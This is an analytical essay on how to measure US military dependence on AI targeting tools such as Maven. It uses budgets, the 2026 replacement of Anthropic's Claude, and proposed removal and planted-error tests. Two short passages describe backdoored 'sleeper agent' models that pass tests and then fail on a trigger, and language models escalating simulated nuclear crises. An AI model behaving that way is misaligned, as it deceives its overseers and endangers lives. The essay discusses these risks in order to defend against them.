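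Large sums can be just as hard to trace. The *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, has a $30.7 billion procurement line called "Major Equipment" for the defence secretary's office. Of that, $29.5 billion would support the "AI Arsenal", a plan for secure data centres and the chips to fill them. Yet the table that itemises the line shows zero for the only entry named after the arsenal, because the money is in a separate request outside the regular annual budget. The table also omits Maven, which the Pentagon funds elsewhere.

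AI also comes bundled with other products. Greenberg Traurig lists $6.8 billion in the 2027 request for building AI into platforms, systems and workflows. If a supplier adds a language model to the planning software a command already uses, the command may sign no new contract, and its dependence on AI could grow while the price of its licence stays the same.

The Pentagon may be slow to use money that Congress has approved. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed a large package of one-time funds in 2025, the government had committed only half of it. An analyst should therefore distinguish between the contract ceiling, the budget request, the sum Congress approves and the sum the Pentagon has committed, because only the last shows that the Pentagon has bought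 something.

An official list of military AI would reduce the need to infer its use from contracts and budgets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2022 that the Pentagon's early attempt at a list had large gaps. It contained 685 projects as of April 2021 but left out classified projects and those funded from operations and maintenance budgets, which often cover software licences. Federal agencies must generally publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. In 2025 GAO also examined the wider plan to connect American sensors and forces, of which Maven is now a central part. According to CSIS's summary, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

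An inspector with two incomplete lists of AI systems can estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a search of a command's contracts finds 60 systems and a survey of its staff finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The survey found half of the systems on the contract list (30 of 60). If it also found half of all the systems in use, the total is about 100. Together the lists contain 80 different systems, so about 20 are on neither. The estimate will be too low if some systems are hard to find by either method, as secret ones would be.

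### Adoption or loss of control

Critics often treat the size of the spending as a danger in itself. In *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon has spent tens of billions of dollars adopting new technology at breakneck speed, and that military AI without safeguards could endanger lives and civil liberties. Defenders can reply that armies also spend heavily on radios and trucks, and nobody takes this as proof that officers have stopped using their own judgment. Probasco says Maven has grown because "people like it".

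She also gives a reason to welcome the new status. Maven lacked formal training and enough computing power, she told DefenseScoop, because the services don't start organising such things until they see a program of record. Feinberg likewise promised rigorous testing and clear accountability in his memo. On this view, the designation makes Maven harder to remove but also brings the money and rules that could keep people in charge of it. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, said Palantir's platform was now in "as permanent a position as a program can get".

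Total spending on AI can't show whether a military depends on it to make decisions. Two headquarters could each pay $10 million a year for the same platform but depend on it to different degrees.

| Record | First headquarters | Second headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Platform licences | $10 million | $10 million |
| Trained targeting analysts | 60, down from 70 | 15, down from 70 |
| Older method | Staff use it one day a month | Closed last year |
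| Operator training | 8 hours on menus, 16 on finding errors | 8 hours on menus |
| Data | Staff load an export into a second system every quarter | Never exported |
| Testing | An independent team plants errors every year | The supplier's own reports |

The first headquarters has adopted the software but paid to remain able to work without it, while the second has probably come to depend on it. Neither conclusion is certain, because the 60 analysts might be badly out of practice and the 15 might be unusually good at spotting mistakes. Staffing and training records show whether a command has the means to check and replace its AI, but test results are needed to show whether those means are enough.

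The Pentagon could help the defenders prove their point by publishing the number of analyst posts, the hours of manual practice and the results of independent tests, without revealing any targets. So far, the public evidence on testing goes against them. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered cuts to the office that independently tests weapons, which affected oversight of 173 programmes, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. Congress then asked for a report on the effects within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending act. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article about a GAO review, says the office had not delivered the report by May 2026. The office has also removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, which POGO has put back online. It is unclear whether the office was ever due to test Maven, but someone has to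 do the rigorous testing that Feinberg promised. A budget line for those testers would be better evidence of control than his promise.

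## What happens when the AI is taken away

A removal test measures what people lose, and how long they take to recover, when they do a task with the AI switched off or replaced. The Pentagon ran an unplanned one in 2026 when, after a dispute with Anthropic, it ordered the company's Claude models out of its systems while it was using them in the war with Iran. The results are patchy because nobody appears to have decided beforehand what to measure, and because Claude stayed in use while its replacements arrived. Still, this is probably the best public record of a military giving up an AI model that its staff used every day.

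### The dispute and the courts

Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports the Pentagon's view that the military has its own procedures for deciding how to use a tool it has bought. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats this history as largely undisputed.

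On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in military work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under two laws. In August a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, and it rejected the retaliation claim (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,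 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Both courts considered whether the military could lose the model in the middle of an operation, as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had feared. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the military has installed it. The company can't see directly how the military uses the model and had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. The Washington majority still took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

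Both courts could be right about the technology, because a model's training can make it refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A command can check for such refusals before an operation by running its usual tasks through the model. In the end the customer, not the supplier, cut off the service.

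At a meeting three days before the order, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened either to blacklist Anthropic or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The California court thought these threats were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The threat of compulsion is modest evidence of dependence, since officials seldom consider forcing a company to supply something they could easily do without. But the threat may have been a bargaining move, and Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

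### Six months to move

The Pentagon quickly found another supplier but took much longer to put another model to work. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, Scientific American reports. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

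The Pentagon also had to find out where Claude was being used. According to a Reuters account of the early phase-out, published in Air Force Times and based mostly on anonymous officials and contractors, the department ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products. Their reports would be the closest thing to a register of military dependence on one model, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published them.

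A register of military reliance on AI has to cover two kinds. A program that sends questions to Claude stops working properly when access ends. Software written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps running, but engineers may struggle to maintain it without the tool. Maven relied on Claude in both ways. It used Claude to answer questions, and two people familiar with the platform told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

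An official said that some staff had gone back to working by hand, using Microsoft Excel for tasks they had previously given to Claude, such as searching large datasets for information. The official called the change wasteful, but the work evidently continued. This is one of the few public accounts of the military working without a language model altogether. The account would be much more useful if someone had timed a few of the tasks and checked the answers.

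Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Michael said most of the move took about six. Saunders may have been too pessimistic or thinking of harder cases. It may also have helped that xAI had agreed to put its model on classified systems before the blacklisting, or the Pentagon may have shortened the checks. Only the certification records would show which explanations are right. They matter because skipping tests to replace a model quickly would reduce the risk of being left without one but increase the risk of relying on a bad one.

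Other users delayed. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. Delay is therefore ambiguous evidence of dependence. If an office needs 200 hours to move its work and sees an even chance that the order will be reversed, waiting saves it 100 hours on average, even if it could manage well with another model.

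The pressure to comply was also uneven. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, before the Pentagon's deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites an internal memo obtained by Breaking Defense.

### When Maven changed models

On 10 September, six months and a week after the formal designation, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", Vincent reports. But according to BBC sources, Claude was in Maven weeks after he said this.

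These accounts may describe different things. Palantir could have made another model the default while some units kept older workflows that used Claude, or the BBC's sources could have been out of date. Michael had an interest in showing that the move was going well, and he didn't say whether his 90 percent referred to users, systems or tasks. If it referred to systems, the remaining tenth could include those hardest to move. Palantir or the Pentagon could presumably settle the matter by counting the requests each model handled on Maven each day.

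The timing may also weaken Palantir's claim that the replacement had no operational impact. Claude was still part of Maven during the Iran campaign, according to Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief. The campaign's 38 days of strikes ended in early April. If Stanley was right that the transition would take more than a month to begin, the replacement models took over after those strikes, in a quieter period when a slower or less accurate tool would have done less visible harm.

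"No operational impact" could also mean that no mission failed, that staff met their deadlines, or that their decisions were just as good. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, gave no measurements of any of these in the interview that Stan describes. He said that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users building applications choose among them. This gives the military a better fallback if it loses a model. Open-weight models are especially useful because a customer can run the model files on its own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy that the military already has.

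Users disagreed about the replacements. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said in September that people on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The models may well have improved in the six months between the two remarks. But people can prefer a tool because it is quick and pleasant to use, and neither remark shows how often the models answered correctly.

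Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", even without the dispute, because a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals. Ma reports that he had earlier explained this reliance by saying that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while other companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers. That suggests the Pentagon depended partly on Anthropic's engineers and what they had built, which a new contract with another developer would not replace.

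All this evidence concerns dependence on a particular model. The military found one hard to replace quickly but replaceable within months. It had warning, permission to keep using the old model in the meantime, and a supplier whose chief executive had offered to help with the handover, so a sudden loss would be harder to manage.

Claude's removal provides little evidence about dependence on Maven, because the platform stayed, along with its maps, approval screens and computer-vision models. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that his service would use Maven without Claude. The swap also didn't test whether staff could work without AI, except for those who went back to Excel.

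### Three ways to take the AI away

Deliberate tests could separate these levels. Switching the AI off would show what people can do on their own. Substituting another system would show how replaceable the supplier is. Quietly degrading the AI so that it makes more mistakes would show whether anyone notices when it goes wrong.

For the first two, a simple ratio gives the size of the loss:

dependence = 1 − (output without the AI ÷ output with it)

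If a hypothetical headquarters vets 400 targets a day with AI and 60 without it, its dependence is 1 − 60/400, or 85 percent. The comparison is fair only if the same people work the same hours to the same standard, on targets of similar difficulty. Adding 30 analysts for the test without AI would make the headquarters look much less dependent than it is.

The result depends on what the testers remove. The figures below are for the same invented headquarters.

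| What the testers remove | Targets vetted a day | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | |
| The language model, with another company's put in its place | 380 | 5% |
| Every language model | 300 | 25% |
| Every AI model, leaving the map and the data | 60 | 85% |
| The whole platform | 20 | 95% |

The Pentagon's removal of Claude was closest to the test in the second row. A headquarters could do very well on that test and still be almost helpless if the platform failed.

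Sankar unintentionally supplied figures for a ratio of this kind. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. At eight hours a day for ten working days, the older method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much as the new one. One person working by hand for four hours would complete a thousandth of the plan, which gives a dependence of 99.9 percent. The figures come from a vendor describing its product's benefits, and they don't show whether the plans were equally good. But if the figures are even roughly right, losing the platform would matter far more than losing Claude did.

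The ratio also has to take account of errors, because staff under pressure can keep up their output by checking less. Suppose that a headquarters with AI vets 400 targets in a day and gets 8 percent wrong, leaving 368 vetted correctly. Without AI, the staff hurry through 120 targets in a day and get 30 percent wrong, leaving 84. Dependence is 70 percent if every target is counted, but 77 percent if only the correct ones are, so a commander who saw only the first figure could overestimate how well the staff had coped. The staff also make 36 mistakes without AI, more than the 32 they made with it on over three times as many targets.

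Recovery time matters as much as the size of the initial drop. Suppose two headquarters both fall from 400 targets a day to 60 when the AI is switched off. If the first recovers steadily over ten days, it falls behind by about 1,700 targets in all (½ × 340 × 10). If the second takes 60 days, it falls behind by about 10,200. Testers should define recovery beforehand, for example as 90 percent of normal output with no more errors than before, so that nobody mistakes the installation of new software for recovery.

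### Same average, different targets

When testers substitute one model for another, they should give both models the same cases. The Pentagon had a good opportunity to do this in 2026, when it had Claude and its possible replacements at the same time, but it has not published a comparison.

Replacing one model with another can change many decisions while barely changing average accuracy. Suppose that in a trial of 200 cases, the old model gets 180 right and the new one gets 176 right. If both are right on 166 of the cases, the old model alone is right on 14 and the new model alone is right on 10. The change of model therefore turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 24 cases, or 12 percent. At 400 targets a day, that would be 48 targets.

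A count of completed work would miss this kind of dependence, because the staff still meet every deadline but strike some different places. The trial would be most informative if reviewers then checked both sets of answers without knowing which model had produced them. If they reached the same final decisions either way, their checking would have made up for the differences between the models. If their decisions changed with the model, the model would be making more of the decision than its official role implies.

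### Making the system quietly worse

Testers could degrade a system by loading an older version of a detector, delaying its data by a day, or hiding a share of its detections. They would do this in an exercise with recorded data, so that nobody acted on the results. The exercise would test whether a staff notices that its software has become less reliable in general, while seeded errors test whether reviewers catch particular mistakes. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps passed an informal version of this test when they disabled algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

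A headquarters can work out in advance how long its staff should take to notice that an AI system has been degraded. Suppose a system normally gets 5 percent of its 400 daily outputs wrong, and testers raise this to 15 percent. Analysts thoroughly check 20 random outputs a day against other evidence and raise the alarm if they find four or more errors. When the system is working normally, they would raise a false alarm on 1.6 percent of days, or about once every two months. When it is degraded, they would raise the alarm on 35 percent of days, so they would notice after about 2.8 days on average.

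Before staff notice the problem, the system would produce about 170 wrong outputs, roughly 110 more than usual. Checking 60 outputs a day would shorten the delay but take three times as much work. If nobody checks outputs against independent evidence, the delay has no limit, and staff will learn of the problem only when something terrible happens or an ally complains.

The calculation assumes that the analysts who check the sample are always right, which they won't be. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly. An enemy who learned to hide one type of launcher might raise the overall error rate by only half a percentage point, too little for this check to detect, while making the software useless against the launchers that mattered most.

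### Skills that fade with disuse

The result of a switch-off test will change over time as people lose practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study covered only examinations the doctors did without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

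Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients, and afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

It is striking that experienced doctors might lose so much in three months, but the result calls for caution because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI beforehand, and the two periods involved different patients. The doctors' workload or attention could also have changed for other reasons. A better trial would compare them with similar doctors at centres that had not yet bought the software. Even so, the study is closer to a removal test than anything the Pentagon has published.

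A similar loss would hardly show in the dependence ratio. If the invented headquarters lost a fifth of its manual output, it would vet 48 targets a day instead of 60, and its dependence would rise only from 85 to 88 percent. The ratio can also rise without anyone losing any skill. If better software doubled the output with AI to 800 targets a day, dependence would rise to 92.5 percent even though the staff could still vet 60 by hand. Commands should therefore always report the manual output alongside the ratio.

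Some skills may fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but if the same is true of targeting, an analyst might lose the habit of keeping track of which reports are old and which sources disagree, yet still recognise a missile launcher in a photograph. A test that used only photographs would not detect that loss.

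### Practising without satellites

Armed forces already train for the loss of technologies they rely on. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, and brought it back in 2015, partly because officers worried that an attack could disable satellite navigation. The US Air Force has jammed satellite signals during Red Flag, its large air combat exercise in Nevada, so crews have to fly and fight without them.

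The war in Ukraine shows why militaries test how they perform without a technology, since an enemy can disrupt it at a time of its own choosing. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, it hit 6 percent of the time. By the dependence formula, the shell lost 91 percent of its effectiveness (1 − 6/70).

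These precedents support testing, but they also show that a fallback can be less capable than the system it replaces. A navigator with a sextant can't place a ship within a few metres, and the Navy only expects a position accurate enough to avoid the rocks and reach port. A targeting staff needs a similar minimum standard, which would depend on what the commander expects it to do when the network is down.

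### Is the test worth its cost?

Commanders have good reasons to resist these tests. A headquarters that worked without AI for one day a month would vet 60 targets that day instead of 400. Over a 30-day month, that would reduce its output by 340 targets out of 12,000, or 2.8 percent. In peacetime, the tests take up training time that staff could spend learning the software they will use in war. During a campaign, the 340 unvetted targets might include a launcher that fires the next morning, so no sensible commander would switch off a working system to collect data.

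Most of this loss is avoidable. If a quarter of the staff worked by hand while the others carried on as usual, the headquarters would lose about 85 targets that day, or 0.7 percent of the month's output. A spare team could also rework the previous day's targets without AI and compare its results with the original decisions, which would take up the team's time but not affect current operations. Staff should get little warning of the test, since people who know when the software will be off will do the hard cases beforehand.

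Secrecy is a more serious objection. An enemy that knew a headquarters lost 85 percent of its output without AI would know how much it could gain by attacking a data centre. The Pentagon could reasonably classify the results and give them to Congress in private, but it has no such reason to hide whether it runs the tests.

Low manual output can be acceptable, just as a company can manage without enough clerks to run its payroll by hand. No dependence ratio is too high in itself. It becomes too high when the manual output doesn't cover the work that can't wait. If the headquarters can examine 60 targets a day by hand and expects 40 urgent ones a day during an outage, 85 percent dependence is tolerable. If it expects 200, it will leave 140 of them unexamined or stop checking properly.

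A commander who accepts low output when staff work without the AI should also accept in writing, before a war, that an outage will mean fewer strikes. Someone has to decide which targets the staff would drop and who would tell the units waiting for support.

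## Which warning signs would appear before a crisis

Dependence tends to build up in roughly this order. A command buys the software and people start using it. The command then moves analysts to other jobs, and those who stay stop practising the older method. Reviewers who no longer do the work themselves begin to check less, and eventually a serious mistake gets through. The most useful warning signs appear between the purchase and the mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight of software agents in general can fail silently long before any visible accident, so there may be plenty of time to find these signs.

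### Ranking the signs

The table ranks nine signs by how useful they are as warnings. The order is a judgment, since no military appears to have published how often each sign occurs in units that depend on AI and in units that don't.

| Sign | When it appears | How well it separates dependence from ordinary use | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more planted errors | Before a real error does harm, if tests are regular | Very well, for silent errors | The command and its inspectors |
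| Staff working by hand can't cover the urgent targets | As soon as someone runs the test | Very well, for loss of the system | The command and its inspectors |
| Manual practice stops, or the command cuts the posts it needs | Months or years ahead | Well, for loss of the system | The command, auditors and partly the public |
| Review time falls although the targets are no easier | Weeks or months ahead | Fairly well | Anyone with the logs |
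| Staff request less information and open fewer original reports | Weeks or months ahead | Fairly well | Anyone with the logs |
| The supplier wins renewals without competition, and nobody has loaded the data into a rival system | A year or more ahead | Well for dependence on that supplier, poorly otherwise | Auditors and partly the public |
| Officers approve nearly everything | At any time | Poorly, unless someone has measured the software's error rate | Anyone with the logs |
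| Spending and user numbers rise | Years ahead | Poorly | The public |
| An inquiry traces a wrongful strike to an AI error | Too late | Very well, for that case | Investigators and sometimes journalists |

The public mostly sees the weaker signs. The main exception is manual practice, which shows up in staffing tables and training orders, so an outsider who can ask only one question should probably ask about that. A command should start with the tests in the top two rows. It needs both, because a headquarters could keep all its analysts and still approve every mistake the software made.

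Comparing easy cases with hard ones makes review logs more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while approvals hold steady, and whether reviews get longer when the work is more complex. A busy week could explain why every review is short, but it is a weaker explanation for officers spending the same 90 seconds on a truck in open desert as on an apartment in a crowded block.

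A very high approval rate is also a more useful warning sign when auditors know how often the software is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, argues that an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong and officers catch half of the errors, they should refuse about five of every 500 recommendations. The chance that they would refuse none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so 500 approvals in a row would be strong evidence that they catch far fewer than half of the errors.

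### How far one sign should change an inspector's mind

Even a good warning sign will appear in some units that don't depend on AI. If 30 of 100 headquarters depend on AI, and a sign appears in 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, it will appear in 24 dependent headquarters and 14 others. An inspector who finds the sign in a headquarters should therefore raise the probability that it is dependent from 30 percent to 24/38, or about 63 percent.

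The same sum is easier to repeat with odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of dependent units with the sign ÷ share of other units with it)

The odds that a headquarters is dependent start at 30 to 70. The first sign appears in 80 percent of dependent headquarters and 20 percent of the others, so finding it multiplies the odds by 4, to 120 to 70. A second independent sign of the same quality multiplies them by 4 again, to 480 to 70, which is a probability of 87 percent. If the inspector looks for the first sign and doesn't find it, the probability falls to about 10 percent, because out of 100 headquarters, 62 would lack the sign and only 6 of those would be dependent.

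A figure of 63 percent gives an inspector good reason to order a proper test, but not to declare the headquarters dependent. If the figure is 87 percent, a commander who declines the test should have to explain why.

The two signs are useful because dependence on AI may cause both of them, but the second step works only if nothing else causes both. A sudden rise in the number of targets, for example, would shorten reviews and reduce requests for more satellite images, even in a headquarters that could easily work without AI.

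Suppose that, among headquarters with short reviews, 90 percent of those that depend on AI and 70 percent of the others also make fewer requests. The second sign then multiplies the odds of dependence by only 90/70, which raises the probability from 63 to 69 percent, rather than to the 87 percent it would reach if the two signs were independent. An inspector who counted five such signs as independent would become almost certain that a headquarters depended on AI, even if one busy month had caused all five.

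To avoid double-counting, an inspector can ask what innocent explanation could account for each sign. If the same explanation would cover two signs, the inspector should count them as little more than one. Short reviews and a closed manual system are a better pair, because a busy month could explain the first but not the second. They still aren't fully independent, since a tight budget could cause both.

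The 80 and 20 percent figures are invented. To find real ones, a service could test 40 headquarters for dependence by planting errors and by switching the AI off, then search their records from a year earlier for each sign. The results would still be rough. If 12 of the 40 proved dependent and 10 of those had shown a given sign, the true share of dependent headquarters that show it beforehand could be anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent.

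### How people would game the measures

Once a measure affects careers, people will find ways to satisfy it. Review time is among the easiest measures to inflate, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. It cites research, including a study of drivers, suggesting that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds. The rule would prevent decisions made too fast for real judgment. But an operator could wait five seconds without considering the attack, and ARI itself says the delay is necessary for judgment but doesn't guarantee it.

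Refusal rates are easy to manipulate. If a general expects staff to refuse 5 percent of targets, staff can refuse the least important ones and approve them the next day. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, so it recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

A department can, without any dishonesty, come to track completed tasks instead of results. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 64 tasks for responsible AI. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times summary of a GAO audit, reports that it had finished 35 of them, or 55 percent, by April 2026, against a target of 76 percent by the end of fiscal 2025. More worryingly, officials counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether responsible AI was being put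 into practice. The Pentagon could therefore reach 100 percent without anyone checking targets more carefully.

Some review designs make it hard to score well without checking the AI's work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including asking people for their own judgment before they see the machine's. It cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from AI. Asking for a separate judgment on every target would be too slow, but a headquarters could do it for a random 5 percent. At 400 targets a day, that would be 20 cases, and if each took six extra minutes, they would add two hours of work for one person.

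The paper also recommends auditing a random sample of the cases in which people agreed with the machine. If 5 percent of approved targets are wrong, an audit of 50 approvals has a 92 percent chance of including at least one wrong target (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The auditors need evidence from outside the original file, or they will repeat the reviewers' mistake. Having people write down why they agreed, a further suggestion, is probably easier to game, because a tired officer can paste in the same sentence each time or have a language model write a new one.

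Planted errors are hard to game only while they stay secret. A supervisor who knows the schedule can warn the shift, and reviewers will learn to recognise cases that all come from last year's exercise. An outside team should choose the cases and vary the timing. The results should usually lead to more training or staff rather than punishment, because reviewers who expect punishment have a reason to warn one another.

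### What changes in a crisis

A headquarters could pass every test in an ordinary month and still do badly in a crisis, when conditions no longer match those in the tests.

A model may be given data unlike the data it was trained on. ARI reports that Maven's computer vision was first trained on images of the Middle East, mostly from the American war in Afghanistan. It was therefore of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded, until engineers added satellite images of the country to its training data. That failure was apparently obvious to users, but they would find it harder to notice if a model worked well in a new country except on one kind of vehicle.

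An enemy will also try to cause mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe false sensor data, corrupted training data and "sleeper agents", which are models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests and go wrong only when a particular trigger appears. The errors planted in tests usually resemble accidental software mistakes, whereas an enemy will look for mistakes that reviewers overlook. A team playing the enemy should therefore design some of the test cases, and good results on the rest shouldn't be taken as evidence that reviewers would catch deception.

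A safeguard that looks sound on paper can fail when crews are short of time. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Then a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, and the system automatically engaged a target that turned out to be a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose account ARI quotes, the director either didn't know that this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment. A drill at full speed might have exposed the problem beforehand.

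These pressures multiply one another. For example, if software gets 5 percent of its recommendations wrong in routine use and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, two wrong recommendations in every 100 get through. If the error rate rises to 20 percent in a crisis and hurried reviewers catch only 30 percent of the errors, 14 get through, seven times as many. A command can estimate its own figures by repeating the planted-error test with images from an unfamiliar region and giving reviewers half the usual time.

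Finally, the opponent may also be using AI, and two systems can make a crisis worse even if neither produces a false detection. For example, one side's software might detect patrols moving closer and recommend dispersing missile launchers. The other side's software then classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack and recommends more patrols. Staff on each side check the reports and find them accurate. If each side's response time has fallen from six hours to ten minutes, 36 responses fit into the time one used to take. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which language models tended to escalate simulated nuclear crises when time was short. Reviewers could not find this problem in the logs of a single headquarters, but they might find it in an exercise where the team playing the opponent had its own AI.

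### Who could keep watch

Commanders can see nearly all the signs and act on them the same day. But they are also judging their own staff, and may not want to learn that a celebrated system has weakened it. Hospitals face a similar conflict. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a clinical example in which senior clinicians and safety teams review the signals every week or month, and again after an incident or a software update. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that the Pentagon now requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of their release, so reviews after updates would matter a great deal there. If a headquarters tested its reviewers only once a year, its latest results could predate several model changes.

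Inspectors general can more easily ask unwelcome questions because the law gives them access to people and records. The Pentagon's inspector general finished a classified evaluation of Maven's integration at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in February 2026. In June it began checking whether officials had acted on that report and four others, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). It had also opened an evaluation of the targeting cycle at US Southern Command, which the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcements* (2026) lists without mentioning AI. That evaluation would be a good opportunity to collect review times and refusals.

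The operational test office, which judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, has the most relevant expertise but has lost many of its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the staffing figures.

| | Before the May 2025 cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Programmes on its oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
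| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the loss. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Some programmes also left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them. But the office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Military Times.

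Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defends this sort of trade: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, since troops who wait years for a tool face danger without it. GAO found a greater risk of hidden faults but no confirmed case of one reaching the troops. Hegseth's argument works best for faults that users notice, such as a radio that won't transmit. If targeting software has a silent error, less testing before delivery moves the risk to an officer who may have no way to see it.

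The Pentagon's own office for responsible AI is smaller still, with only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* records that officials told GAO that month that the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the office. Other parts of the department do most of the detailed work, so the three don't have to review everything, but they could hardly notice if those other parts had stopped doing it.

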